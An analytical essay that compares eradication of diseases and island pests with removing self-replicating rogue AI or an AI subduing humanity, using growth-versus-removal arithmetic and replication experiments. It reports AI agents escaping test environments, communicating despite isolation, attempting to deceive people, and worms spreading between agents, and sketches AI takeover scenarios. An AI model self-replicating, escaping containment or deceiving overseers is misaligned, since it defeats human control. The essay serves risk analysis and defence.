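# How far the eradication of diseases and pests is a guide to eliminating rogue AI, or to AI subduing humans

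## What eradication means and the two campaigns it is compared with

Writers on AI risk sometimes imagine one of two campaigns. In the first, people try to remove a rogue AI from the world's computers. "Rogue" here means that the AI acts outside human control and against the intentions of its developers and users. In these scenarios it has usually also copied itself onto machines in many countries. In the second campaign, an AI tries to subdue humanity, which means ending people's ability to mount organised resistance, whether or not it kills them. Neither campaign has ever taken place. The closest thing to a track record is more than a century of attempts to get rid of diseases, rats, goats and other things that multiply.

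Both campaigns appear in policy work. In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise in which players advised the US President during a cyberattack. Partway through, they learned that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents (programs that plan and act on their own over many steps), which were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure for unknown reasons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes the other campaign, in which an AI that someone has released hacks into robots to gain a physical foothold, puts down resistance and then slowly rebuilds infrastructure under its control. The same passage warns that after the release of a single powerful system "there may be no wrestling back control", meaning that the first campaign, eliminating rogue AI, could fail. Whether the history of eradication supports that warning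 depends first on what "eradication" means.

### Control, elimination, eradication, extinction

Public health has the most careful vocabulary for eradication and related goals. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* reports the definitions that a workshop of specialists agreed on in 1997. Control means holding a disease down to a locally acceptable level through continuing work, as with diarrhoeal diseases. Elimination means bringing cases to zero in one area, where work must continue because the disease can return. Eradication means bringing the infection to zero worldwide, permanently, so that the work can stop, as with smallpox. Extinction means that the agent no longer exists anywhere, in nature or in a laboratory. Dowdle gives no example of extinction, since laboratories still hold smallpox virus.

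Dowdle also distinguishes eliminating a disease from eliminating the infection that causes it. A country can do the first without the second. For example, health workers can bring cases of neonatal tetanus to zero while the bacterium stays in the soil. A company might likewise stop a rogue AI from doing any harm on its network while copies of the AI remain on the company's machines.

Pest ecologists use "eradication" more broadly. *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests* (Bomford and O'Brien 2020) defines it as permanently removing every wild population of the pest from "a defined area", in a campaign with a fixed end date. The area can be a single nature reserve. According to a document from the CDC, the US public health agency, a group of disease specialists once proposed much the same usage for medicine, with "regional eradication" replacing "elimination". In Dowdle's terms, though,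 clearing an island of rats is usually elimination, because rats remain on the mainland and someone has to keep inspecting the boats. Much of the confusion about how often eradication works comes from this difference in usage.

### Two diseases and a thousand islands

Two diseases have been eradicated by Dowdle's standard. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and rinderpest, a virus that devastated cattle and other hoofed animals, became the second in 2011. *Eradications of vertebrate pests in Australia* (2020) calls rinderpest probably the most remarkable of the recent large-scale successes. Campaigns against malaria, yellow fever and yaws (a bacterial infection of the skin and bones) failed. Those against polio and guinea worm were already running when Dowdle wrote, and neither has finished. Dowdle adds that in 1993 an international task force reviewed more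 than 80 infectious diseases and judged six eradicable.

Attempts to eradicate invasive vertebrates from islands, by contrast, have usually succeeded. Australians cleared goats from Norfolk Island in 1857, apparently the first success of its kind. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) counted 1,550 attempts on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019 and reported a success rate of 88%. More than half of the attempts were against rats.

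That number comes from 1,081 successes in 1,227 completed attempts, which exclude another 167 campaigns after which the animals came back. If those count as failures, as they should for anyone interested in permanent removal, the rate is about 78%. Spatz and colleagues also note that people tend not to report failures. Many of the islands are tiny. In the successful rat campaigns, the median was around ten hectares, or about fourteen football pitches. Of the 1,081 successes, 893 were on uninhabited islands. The success rate on inhabited islands was 82%.

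The records of disease and pest eradication differ so much partly because successes are counted differently. Each island is a separate trial, whereas smallpox counts as one success, even though it required every country to reach zero cases. If health officials counted by country, they could list many successes against measles and polio, while ecologists counting by continent would have almost none. In the 1990s, Bomford and O'Brien could find no well-established introduced pest that had been eradicated from any continent, despite many attempts. Campaigns have since moved on to larger islands and even parts of continents, but most of the record still comes from small islands.

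Differences in method explain the rest. Of the successful rat campaigns, 95% relied on poison, and since the 1990s aircraft have been able to spread it over a whole island without anyone having to find individual rats. A campaign against a human disease has to reach people individually, usually with their consent, and sometimes in places that have no clinic or are at war. Island managers can also choose their islands, and presumably start with the ones they expect to clear.

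### The six conditions

This work's list of conditions for eradication is more useful here than a percentage from ten-hectare islands, which is no guide to the internet. Bomford and O'Brien, who worked for an Australian government research bureau, first published the list in 1995, and New Zealand's conservation department has since used it to judge proposed campaigns. They drew on goat hunts on New Zealand islands, the removal of coypus (large South American rodents) from England, and a study of attempts to eradicate human diseases. They regard the first three conditions as essential and use the other three to decide whether eradication is a better choice than continuing control.

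The first condition is that removal outpaces increase at every density. If a population grows at rate *r* when nothing removes its members, and the campaign removes them at rate *h*, the population shrinks only while *h* > *r*. Feral goats under culling can increase by 75% a year, so hunters who shoot after the breeding season must take about 43 of every 100 animals (0.75 ÷ 1.75) to hold the number steady. They must keep that up as the herd thins, when the survivors have more food and each one takes longer to find. If *h* drops below *r* at some low number, the decline stops there. Bomford and O'Brien quote the ecologist Graeme Caughley, who thought most attempts ended as "unplanned and undesired exercises in sustained yield harvesting".

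Second, no more of the species may come in from outside. Scotland eradicated an isolated population of fewer than 5,000 muskrats, but campaigns failed on the European continent, where muskrats were widespread. California claimed 27 successful insect eradications, but 15 of them were of the same species, the oriental fruit fly. People can also bring a pest back deliberately. Australian recreational hunters have apparently reintroduced goats in order to hunt them.

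The third condition, that every breeding animal is at risk, means that no group of animals can be beyond the campaign's reach, though no method has to catch them all at once. If some animals inherit a wariness of traps or a resistance to the poison, the campaign will remove the others and leave those. The usual remedy is to combine methods. Removing every possum from Kapiti Island in New Zealand took traps, poison and trained dogs. The fourth condition is that the animals can be detected at low density. Campaigners don't need an exact count, but they need an index of numbers that stays accurate close to zero to tell whether they have removed all the animals or only nearly all.

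The last two conditions concern the campaigners more than the pest. Benefits must exceed costs, and whether they do can depend on the discount rate (how much less a future benefit counts than a present one). In Bomford and O'Brien's hypothetical example, eradication may pay for itself within 30 years at a discount rate of zero but does not at 10%. The social and political setting must also be favourable. When the US Navy set out to shoot the feral goats on San Clemente Island, off California, from helicopters, a group called Give Our Animals Time sued. The Navy had to use non-lethal methods instead, which did not work.

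Bomford and O'Brien scored three Australian cases against the list:

| Condition | Feral goats, whole mainland | Rabbits, whole mainland | Foxes, one nature reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal outpaces increase at every density | probably not | probably not | yes |
| No immigration | no | yes | uncertain |
| Every breeding animal at risk | probably | probably not | yes |
| Detection at low density | probably not | probably not | uncertain |
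| Benefits exceed costs | probably not | no | probably |
| Favourable social and political setting | uncertain | probably | yes |

The fox case comes closest, but even it requires continuing work. Clearing the reserve cost about $18,000, and baiting the surrounding farms to stop young foxes from moving back in cost about $16,000 every year after that.

Two factors outside the list also make eradication easier. One is an early start, because a new arrival occupies little ground. The other is slow dispersal, which seems to matter more than slow breeding, at least in one British comparison. Britain eradicated muskrats and coypus, which breed fast but don't travel far. Its campaign against mink, which breed more slowly but travel much further, failed.

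Lists from public health are shorter and cover the same ground. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to use elimination and eradication correctly in infectious disease reporting* (2025) gives three criteria on which most sources agree: a way to interrupt transmission, a test good enough to track it, and no reservoir outside humans. A reservoir is a place or host where the target survives out of the campaign's reach. Influenza fails the third criterion because it passes between people and animals, and tetanus fails it because it lives in the environment. Dowdle is a little less strict about reservoirs and accepts that a campaign can succeed despite one if there are tools that can reach it.

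### The argument from analogy

Applied to either of the imagined campaigns, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A campaign can eradicate a population that renews itself only if certain conditions hold.
2. The target in question, a rogue AI or humanity, meets those conditions or fails some of them.
3. The conditions bear on this target in the same way as they bear on rats and viruses.
4. So its eradication is likely, or unlikely.

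People who use the comparison mostly argue about the second premise and leave the third unstated. That is fairly safe for the first three conditions, which are close to arithmetic. A population that grows faster than people remove it will not disappear, whether it consists of goats or of programs on rented servers. The pessimistic form of the argument is therefore stronger than the optimistic one. If a target clearly fails an essential condition, eradication will fail whatever the target is made of. Meeting the conditions only makes eradication possible, and 146 island campaigns failed outright even though managers in that field pick their targets. The verdicts also go out of date, because, as Dowdle points out, a new tool can make it possible to eradicate a disease that could not be eradicated before.

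The third premise is harder to defend when the target can plan. Goats learn to avoid hunters, but they can't find out what the hunters intend to do next year, as people or a capable AI might. Conditions five and six presuppose that a human society, with budgets and courts, is running the campaign. Nobody could expect a lawsuit to make an AI that was trying to subdue humanity switch to gentler methods. That AI's aim would also differ from eradication, because it could succeed by breaking up organised resistance, which takes far less than finding the last person.

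### Weeds, pythons and brooms

The comparison is older than today's AI agents. In *AI weeds*, a 2018 World Economic Forum essay, the former diplomat Joelle Jenny imagined low-level programs that can hide, copy themselves and rewrite their own code. They spread through the internet, clog memory and bandwidth, and settle in "spaces from which we cannot extirpate them", though Jenny did not expect them to end the world. In terms of the six conditions, Jenny assumes that part of the population would never be at risk. Her only argument for this is the resemblance to weeds on an old building. Her remedies (better security habits, legislation, kill switches) are mostly means of prevention and control.

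*Python Hunting*, a 2025 law article by Stone and Stone, compares abandoned robots to the Burmese pythons in the Florida Everglades. Pet owners probably released the first pythons, and the state now pays hunters to kill them, though the article says this is apparently a losing battle. Stone and Stone expect owners to abandon delivery robots, autonomous taxis and military machines in the same way, and their proposals include licences for makers and owners, kill switches and bounties. The comparison works well for careless release and the difficulty of finding someone to sue. It works much less well for eradication, because delivery robots do not reproduce. Their growth rate, *r*, is zero unless a factory builds more, so any steady removal effort that can reach all of them will eventually eliminate them.

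The closest use of the comparison is in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, where the philosopher Maarten Boudry considers AI systems that reproduce in the wild without human supervision, which he calls feral. He argues that every attempt to stamp them out would favour the ones best at evading it. He takes the point from the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who liken imperfect containment to the overuse of antibiotics. Boudry therefore accepts that eradication would probably fail, but he denies that the failure would be a catastrophe. Defenders have fought computer viruses for decades without a final victory or a disaster, and he expects feral AI to lead to a similar arms race, with well-behaved AI systems doing much of the hunting. In Dowdle's terms, he predicts control. He allows one exception, an AI that improves itself too fast for anyone to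 respond, but he finds that scenario very implausible.

### What has happened so far, and whether to call it rogue

Boudry's feral systems do not yet exist, as far as anyone knows, though the news of 2026 could suggest otherwise. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four things that reports tend to conflate. Breaking in means getting unauthorised access to somebody's system. Breaking out means leaving the environment meant to contain the AI. Both have happened, most famously when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, the UK's AI Security Institute then disclosed that models under test had tried to trick real people into adding malicious code to a public software project. Sourbut's other two types, full escape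 and insider infiltration, remain hypothetical. Insider infiltration, as its name suggests, has more to do with a position inside an organisation than with spread.

Full escape is the type that matters for the first campaign. If an agent breaks out but its weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) stay on the developer's servers, it still depends on those servers, and the developer can shut them down. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) shows that a fairly small model can copy itself to other machines. In a test, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four virtual machines on three continents, using a different security hole each time. This would be harder for the largest models, which would need to steal or recreate their own weights and then find specialised hardware to run on.

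Some people object to the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Mawson (2026), in *AI breaks through to the other side*, reports experts' view that the behaviour is a by-product of models relentlessly pursuing the tasks people gave them. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames the companies, calling it "spectacularly negligent" to give an agent hacking tools and let it run for days unwatched. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, adds that the label lets those companies avoid blame, and that OpenAI's agents do not seem to have broken any restriction placed on them when they got into Australian and US government databases. That may be right about the databases, but it does not fit the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and they found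 a way to communicate anyway. In *Going rogue*, by contrast, Haggstrom regards that incident as the clearest warning shot so far.

The comparison with eradication doesn't depend on settling much of this dispute. None of the six conditions concerns motive, and rats overran islands without any intent to rebel. The objection does matter for persistence. A removal campaign presupposes a target that keeps copying itself, but an agent that breaks into a database to finish a test has no use for the database once the test ends. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* acknowledges that current systems may lack any lasting motivation to keep copying themselves. People could provide that motivation, however, and the paper predicts that criminals and state-aligned groups will have reason to release self-copying agents on purpose. Such an agent would be obeying someone, at least at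 first, but clearing it from the world's computers would take much the same work as clearing one that had rebelled.

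## Speed of copying against speed of removal

Bomford and O'Brien's first condition, that removal must outpace increase at every density, follows from a short equation. Take a population of *N* members. Growth adds *rN* members per unit of time and the campaign takes away *hN*, so the population changes at the rate

d*N*/d*t* = (*r* − *h*)*N*

If the removal rate *h* is larger than the copying rate *r*, the population shrinks exponentially and falls from *N* members to one in about ln(*N*) ÷ (*h* − *r*) units of time.

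The time needed to remove every copy depends heavily on how far the removal rate *h* exceeds the copying rate *r*. Suppose a million copies of a program are running and their number doubles every three days, which makes *r* about 0.23 a day. A campaign that removes 26% of them a day (*h* = 0.30) takes 200 days to get down to the last copy. One that removes 39% a day (*h* = 0.50) takes 51 days.

Stopping growth in this example means removing about 21% of the copies each day, however many there are. That is 21 machines a day if there are a hundred copies, and some 210,000 a day if there are a million. Each month of delay multiplies the number of machines that must be cleared each day by about a thousand.

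In reality, *r* falls as food or free machines run out, and in some populations also when very few members are left. A constant *r* is close enough for the early growth of a population with plenty of room.

### The losses that stop growth

If a population multiplies by a factor *G* between rounds of removal, each round has to remove 1 − 1/*G* of it just to keep it from growing. The table applies this to five cases.

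| Population | Doubling time | Loss needed each day | Each month | Each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans growing 2% a year | 35 years | 0.005% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Humans growing 4% a year | 18 years | 0.01% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Feral goats growing 75% a year | 15 months | 0.15% | 5% | 43% |
| Norway rats at their laboratory maximum | 46 days | 1.5% | 37% | 99.6% |
| Digital replicator | 3 days | 21% | 99.9% | practically all |

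The rat figures come from well-fed laboratory colonies, and wild rats usually breed more slowly. The three days in the last row are a round number. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman, who work at the AI company Anthropic, expect a doubling time "of days" for a small AI that spreads across household devices.

The frequency of removal makes a large difference when a pest breeds fast. A trapper who takes 1.5% of the rats every day keeps their number steady, while one who comes once a year has to take 99.6% to do the same. This is one reason island managers try to poison every rat within a few weeks.

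The growth rates in the human rows are high. World population grew at a little over 2% a year at its fastest, in the 1960s, and now grows at less than 1%. The 4% is roughly the growth rate of the Hutterites, a North American farming community, in the first half of the twentieth century, when their women had about ten children each. In China, Japan and much of Europe, deaths already exceed births, so without immigration *r* is negative there even with no eradication campaign.

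A loss of 4% a year would therefore shrink almost any human population. But for the whole world, that is more than 300 million people a year. The Second World War killed perhaps 70 to 85 million people over six years, or around half a percent of humanity a year, and world population kept growing.

Births would matter even less in a fast campaign. To reduce eight billion people to none in ten years, an attacker would have to remove 89.8% of the survivors each year if nobody had children, and 90.2% if everyone had children at the Hutterite rate. People can't outbreed a serious attacker, so their safety depends almost entirely on keeping *h* low. An AI that only wanted to subdue them would not need losses on that scale. An organised resistance can also grow much faster than a population, because it recruits adults who are already alive.

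### Moa and rats

New Zealand offers a natural comparison of slow and fast breeders. The moa were nine species of flightless birds, the largest weighing more than 200 kilograms. They bred slowly. Growth marks in their leg bones suggest that some took up to ten years to mature, and a female seems to have laid only one or two eggs at a time.

Polynesian settlers reached the islands in the thirteenth century, and the moa were extinct within roughly 150 years. Richard Holdaway and colleagues estimated in 2014 that only about two thousand people were needed to cause this. The settlers hunted the birds, collected the eggs and burned the forest, with no plan to eradicate anything. Because *r* was so low, this was enough to keep *h* above *r* for several generations.

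The same settlers brought the Pacific rat with them and trapped it in large numbers for food. It still lives in parts of New Zealand.

Judged by breeding alone, humans look more like moa than rats, and they probably breed even more slowly than moa, since a person takes well over ten years to mature and usually has one child at a time. But slow breeding was fatal to the moa because they also could not keep *h* down. They had evolved without mammals hunting them on the ground, and they could neither work out what the hunters were doing nor organise against them. The moa are good evidence that a small number of attackers with no strategy can wipe out a slow-breeding species that does not defend itself, but weak evidence about a species that does.

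### Copying a file and running a model

Software can copy itself using very few resources, which might put rogue AI at the opposite extreme. The best example of such rapid copying is SQL Slammer, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help) that spread in January 2003. David Moore and other network researchers found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Holding that number steady would have required cleaning about 8% of the infected machines every second. Within ten minutes Slammer had reached some 90% of the machines it could infect, at least 75,000 in all. Growth stopped because few vulnerable machines were left, before any removal campaign could have begun.

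The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, less text than a short email. It did nothing except spread, and each machine it infected already had everything the worm needed to run.

An AI model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, about 140 million times the size of the Slammer worm. Copying it over an ordinary 100-megabit connection takes more than an hour. That is still far quicker than any mammal can reproduce, so if copying the file were the only obstacle to an AI's spread, the comparison with rats would fail.

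The larger obstacle is running the model, because its weights have to stay in memory while it runs, and that much fast memory is expensive. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by the research group Palisade, reports tests in which even the smaller models ran on specialised processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone of such a model would fill the memory of more than sixty of those processors.

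The *N* in the equation should count running copies, because a weights file on a disk neither acts nor spreads by itself. Someone can start it up later, though, so stored copies still matter if the aim is eradication.

Zhou and Freeman tested how far this obstacle could shrink. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory, for about $55 apiece, and split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across them. No single box could hold the model, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or about 34,000 a day. If one attempt to spread took 100,000 tokens, which is only a guess, it would last about three days, and the new copy would then need another 15 boxes. On hardware like this, a doubling time of days seems plausible, but not one of seconds.

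A model small enough to run on a single cheap device doesn't need several machines working together, but it is less competent. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a one-billion-parameter model, a 768-megabyte file, on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model followed Saxton's three rules, but it also tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. This was one person's evening experiment, but an agent with that error rate would have trouble completing the many steps needed to copy itself.

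*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that frontier models are relatively small, so a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on a cluster nobody monitors. Nolan's article instead emphasises that the largest models have to run in data centres, where developers can watch them and shut them down. Both can be right, because a developer can't shut down a stolen copy on someone else's servers.

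The high cost of running a large model keeps *r* low, so a campaign that could find the copies would need to remove only a small percentage of them to outpace the copying. But even three remaining copies might each do a great deal of harm. Rats on an island do harm roughly in proportion to their number, so a low growth rate is reassuring for rats in a way that it isn't for AI.

### What replicators have managed in tests

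AI models have quickly improved at the skills needed for self-replication. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering the separate abilities an AI would need to copy itself and survive. They tested five frontier models and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models passed many of the tasks.

Palisade's tests, published in May 2026, tested the components together. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, got a working copy running on the target machine in 6% of runs. The success rate was 16% for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 81% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 33% over a similar period.

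The jump from 6% to 81% in nine months is remarkable, but two details of the set-up limit its use for estimating *r*. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen, a smaller open-weight model. The targets were also deliberately weak, each with a single easily exploited flaw and no defences.

The percentages also leave out runs in which the model refused the task. The largest Qwen model succeeded in 19% of the runs where it cooperated, but it refused in 77 of 124, so only 7% of all runs produced a working copy. Refusal slows accidental spread but does little to slow deliberate release, because anyone who wants a replicator can choose a model that refuses less often. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen, for example, refused in 11 of 59 runs and succeeded in a third of the rest.

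Breaking into the target machine was often easier than copying the model to it. The largest Qwen model gained full control of the target in 64% of its runs, but the agent it assigned to the copying found the model files in only 26% of them. An older, smaller Qwen gained control in 36% of runs and never produced a running copy. This fits the view that the bottleneck is getting a model to work on a new machine.

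In the test across three continents, the agent set up three copies in succession in 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. If every copy worked at that pace without failing, the population would double in less than an hour. In a separate test with the larger Qwen, later copies succeeded in only 6 to 9% of their attempts. If each copy made one attempt an hour and succeeded 6% of the time, the population would double in about half a day. Both calculations assume an endless supply of badly protected servers with 80-gigabyte processors. No such supply exists, so the actual doubling time would depend mostly on how quickly the copies found new servers of this kind.

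A low success rate matters less if failed attempts carry no penalty. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), researchers released an AI worm into an isolated test network with many kinds of machine. Each copy needed only a single graphics processor. Individual attacks were unreliable, but the worm still spread because its copies kept returning to difficult targets until something worked.

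On a defended network, each failed attempt would also give people time to find the copy and remove it. If a copy makes *r* new ones a day and survives for an average of 1/*h* days, it leaves *r*/*h* successors on average. Epidemiologists call this average the basic reproduction number, or *R*0, when no host is immune yet. The population of copies shrinks if the average is below one, which restates the first condition.

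### Anthropic's forecast and its critics

Anthropic's other main experiment concerned cheap devices rather than servers. The researchers set up eight cloud machines to behave like Android devices, planted a worm on one and told it to spread to the others. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four trials out of five.

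According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the devices had an open port that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2, which did the reasoning, ran on a separate server throughout because the devices were too small for it, so it did not itself spread.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate what its headline claimed. He pointed out that the researchers' own software had started the agents and told them to spread. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Reuters that running a small model on cheap TVs did not make a security crisis. He found the post technically interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in it.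 Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, also quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University. Ji said the likelihood of such a scenario is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". Ji thought it reasonable to consider the scenario after the summer's rogue AI incidents but warned against treating it as a prediction.

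Kurtzer's criticism is right about break-ins, because an experiment with no security defences can't show how many real devices a worm would get into. The criticism applies less to the later steps of setting up a model on unfamiliar hardware, where so many of Palisade's runs failed. Anthropic's results are more impressive here, because a 9-billion-parameter model got itself or another model working on eight of nine types of hardware. Palisade tested easy break-ins on powerful servers, while Anthropic tested set-up on weak devices without break-ins. Nobody has yet combined the two by letting a small model spread across protected household devices with no outside server to direct it. Zhou and Freeman themselves write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

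They do forecast that one could come soon. Their rough estimate is that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. As of early December, no public test appears to show that this has happened. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter Qwen, a small model, completed the whole cycle in May, but on data-centre processors. Matching GLM-5.2 on Anthropic's test would not be conclusive either, because that test leaves out so much.

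An AI replicator's growth rate may also rise after release. When small models in Anthropic's tests left notes for later copies, the first generation managed to set up a model 45% of the time, and the most successful later generation managed it 84% of the time. A rat population's maximum *r*, by contrast, changes over many generations, if at all. With an AI replicator, responders may have to recalculate the required removal rate as early as the second week.

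### Why cleaning half may not be enough

A replicator that spreads only as text avoids almost all the cost of running a model, because its victims are already running models at their owners' expense. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built such a worm for OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents with more than 40,000 active installations. The worm consists of instructions that one agent passes to another, and it carries no model weights. In 2,250 trials on an isolated network, using five different models, 63% of attacks completed the full cycle of infection and onward spread.

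The researchers then calculated how far the worm would spread across the whole platform. They assumed that each agent meets five others in every cycle of interaction and that a cleaned agent can catch the worm again. With 5% of infected agents cleaned per cycle, about 95% of agents would be infected in the long run, even if they all used the most resistant of the five models. With half cleaned per cycle, between 37% and 58% would still be infected, depending on the model.

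This result follows from the same arithmetic as the goats. Against the most resistant model, 40% of attacks succeed, so while most agents are still healthy, each infected agent infects two of its five contacts, and one case becomes three. To stop a population that triples each cycle from growing, two thirds of it must be removed per cycle (1 − 1/3), so removing half is not enough. The infection therefore grows until so many contacts already have it that new cases only just replace the cleaned ones.

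In the paper's formula, if *k* is the number of contacts, *s* the success rate and *γ* the share cleaned per cycle, the share infected in the long run is

1 − ln(1/(1 − *γ*)) ÷ ln(1 + *ks*)

With *γ* = 0.5 and *ks* = 2, this gives 1 − 0.69/1.10, or 37%. For the least resistant model, *ks* is 4.2 and the result is 58%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent cleaning alone cannot prevent the worm from taking over much of the platform, but their formula doesn't support quite so strong a claim. It predicts that the share of agents infected will eventually fall to zero if people clean more than 67% of infected agents per cycle for the most resistant model, or 81% for the least resistant. Those rates are demanding, but whether they are achievable depends on the length of a cycle. A competent security team could clean 81% of infected agents every month, but would need automation to do so every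 minute. The projection also assumes that every agent is equally connected, and it relies on laboratory success rates because nobody has released the worm.

More encouragingly, OpenClaw already includes a setting that isolates an agent from the rest of its machine, and in the paper's tests it stopped the worm completely. That brings *r* to zero, so any steady rate of cleaning will then eliminate the worm. Network operators similarly dealt with Slammer in 2003 by blocking its traffic instead of cleaning machines one by one. Microsoft had released a patch six months before the outbreak, but most owners of the infected machines had not installed it. Zhang and colleagues examined how people had configured OpenClaw and found that almost nobody had turned on the protective settings.

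## Spread without symptoms

A campaign can only remove hosts it has found, so the removal rate *h* depends on how soon an infection can be detected. For most human diseases, detection has to wait for symptoms. If people pass the infection on before they have symptoms, even a fast response may come too late to stop them infecting others.

### The silent share

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, tried to explain why health services had stopped SARS, a new coronavirus disease that killed at least 800 people in 2003. With no vaccine, health workers relied on isolating people with symptoms and on tracing and quarantining their contacts. In the paper's model, the success of these methods depends on the basic reproduction number, *R*0, and on the silent share, θ (theta), which is the proportion of infections that come from people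 who have not yet developed symptoms or never will.

Of the *R*0 infections that an average case causes, *R*0 × θ happen silently. Suppose health workers isolate every case perfectly as soon as symptoms appear. They prevent all the later infections and none of the silent ones, so the outbreak dies out only if

*R*0 × θ < 1

With an *R*0 of 3, the outbreak fades only if θ is under one third. If θ is 30%, a hundred cases lead to 90 more, and those lead to 81. If θ is 40%, a hundred cases lead to 120 and then 144, even though the health workers have made no mistakes.

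In practice, isolation prevents only some of the infections that would follow symptoms. If that share is ε, each case infects *R*0 × (1 − ε + εθ) others, where θ is the share of transmission that occurs without symptoms. Isolation stops the spread only if this number is below 1. With an *R*0 of 3, θ must be under 26% if isolation is 90% effective, and under 11% if it is 75% effective. If *R*0 is above 4, isolation that is 75% effective fails even when nobody spreads the disease without symptoms.

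Fraser and colleagues estimated both numbers for four viruses. The fourth column below multiplies the top of each range.

| Virus | *R*0 | θ | Highest *R*0 × θ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 | under 11% | 0.4 | Effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | 2 | Isolation with contact tracing is enough |
| Pandemic influenza | under 21 | 30–50% | 10 | Very hard to control even with both |
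| HIV | 1–5 | over 80% | 5 | Both would have done little early on |

SARS was unusually easy to contain. Patients seem to have been most infectious five to ten days after they fell ill, which gave hospitals time to isolate them. Some estimates of its *R*0 are as high as 7, but even that would give a product of only about 0.8.

The influenza row looks worse than it should because its *R*0 of 21 comes from an outbreak in a boys' boarding school. Estimates for past pandemics are mostly between 1.5 and 3. At an *R*0 of 2, perfect isolation would keep the number of influenza cases roughly steady in the worst case. The larger problem is that contact tracers would usually arrive too late, because symptoms take about two days to appear and people are infectious for only three or four.

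When tracers arrive in time, they can quarantine people who have no symptoms yet, which isolation alone can't do. In the model, tracing cuts transmission by up to another factor of four if isolation is more than 90% effective. But tracing has to start from a visible case, and when θ is very high, most chains of infection contain too few visible cases for tracers to follow.

A delay in isolating patients has the same effect as a lack of symptoms. In Hong Kong, SARS patients entered hospital two or more days after falling ill, and the model counts anyone they infected in that time towards θ, because θ depends on when isolation begins. A disease with obvious symptoms can therefore have a high θ if nobody acts on them.

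Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, call the two numbers "a useful rule of thumb" and describe what the numbers leave out. Symptoms are less useful when they resemble those of other illnesses. Mass testing can find silent carriers, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic. A few people often cause most of the infections, so tracing backwards from a case to its source can be more useful than tracing forwards. They also point out that "under control" can mean no transmission in an area, a shrinking outbreak or merely a tolerable number of severe cases, and that an outbreak may be controllable in one sense but not another.

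Parag (2024), in *How to measure the controllability of an infectious disease?*, models some outbreaks that seem to be under control but would start growing again if the combined delay in surveillance and response rose above one or two weeks. The people running a campaign cannot tell from a falling case count how close they are to that limit.

### Smallpox and polio

Smallpox was very easy to recognize. Nearly everyone who caught it developed a distinctive rash, and most transmission came after the rash appeared. Vaccinators could show villagers a photograph of the rash and ask whether they had seen anyone with it. In the last years of the campaign, they concentrated on finding cases and vaccinating the people around them, which was much less work than vaccinating whole countries.

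About 1 polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, and the rest cause either no symptoms or a mild illness that is hard to identify as polio. A local outbreak can infect 200 people and still have a 37% chance of paralysing nobody (0.995^200). Isolating paralysed children would barely slow the virus, because almost all transmission comes from people nobody suspects are infected.

Health workers therefore look for poliovirus in sewage. *WHO EMR Polio Bulletin Issue No.1434, Week 12* (2026), from the World Health Organization's Eastern Mediterranean office, lists 52 cases of wild polio in 2025, all in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and 741 positive sewage samples. If 1 in 200 infections causes paralysis, 52 cases imply about 10,000 infections. The true number is probably higher, because vaccinated children can carry the virus with very little risk of paralysis.

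Sewage sampling can trace the virus to a neighbourhood but not to a person. It also requires sewers, and Dawn (2026) reported that parts of Pakistan have no proper drainage, so the virus could circulate there undetected.

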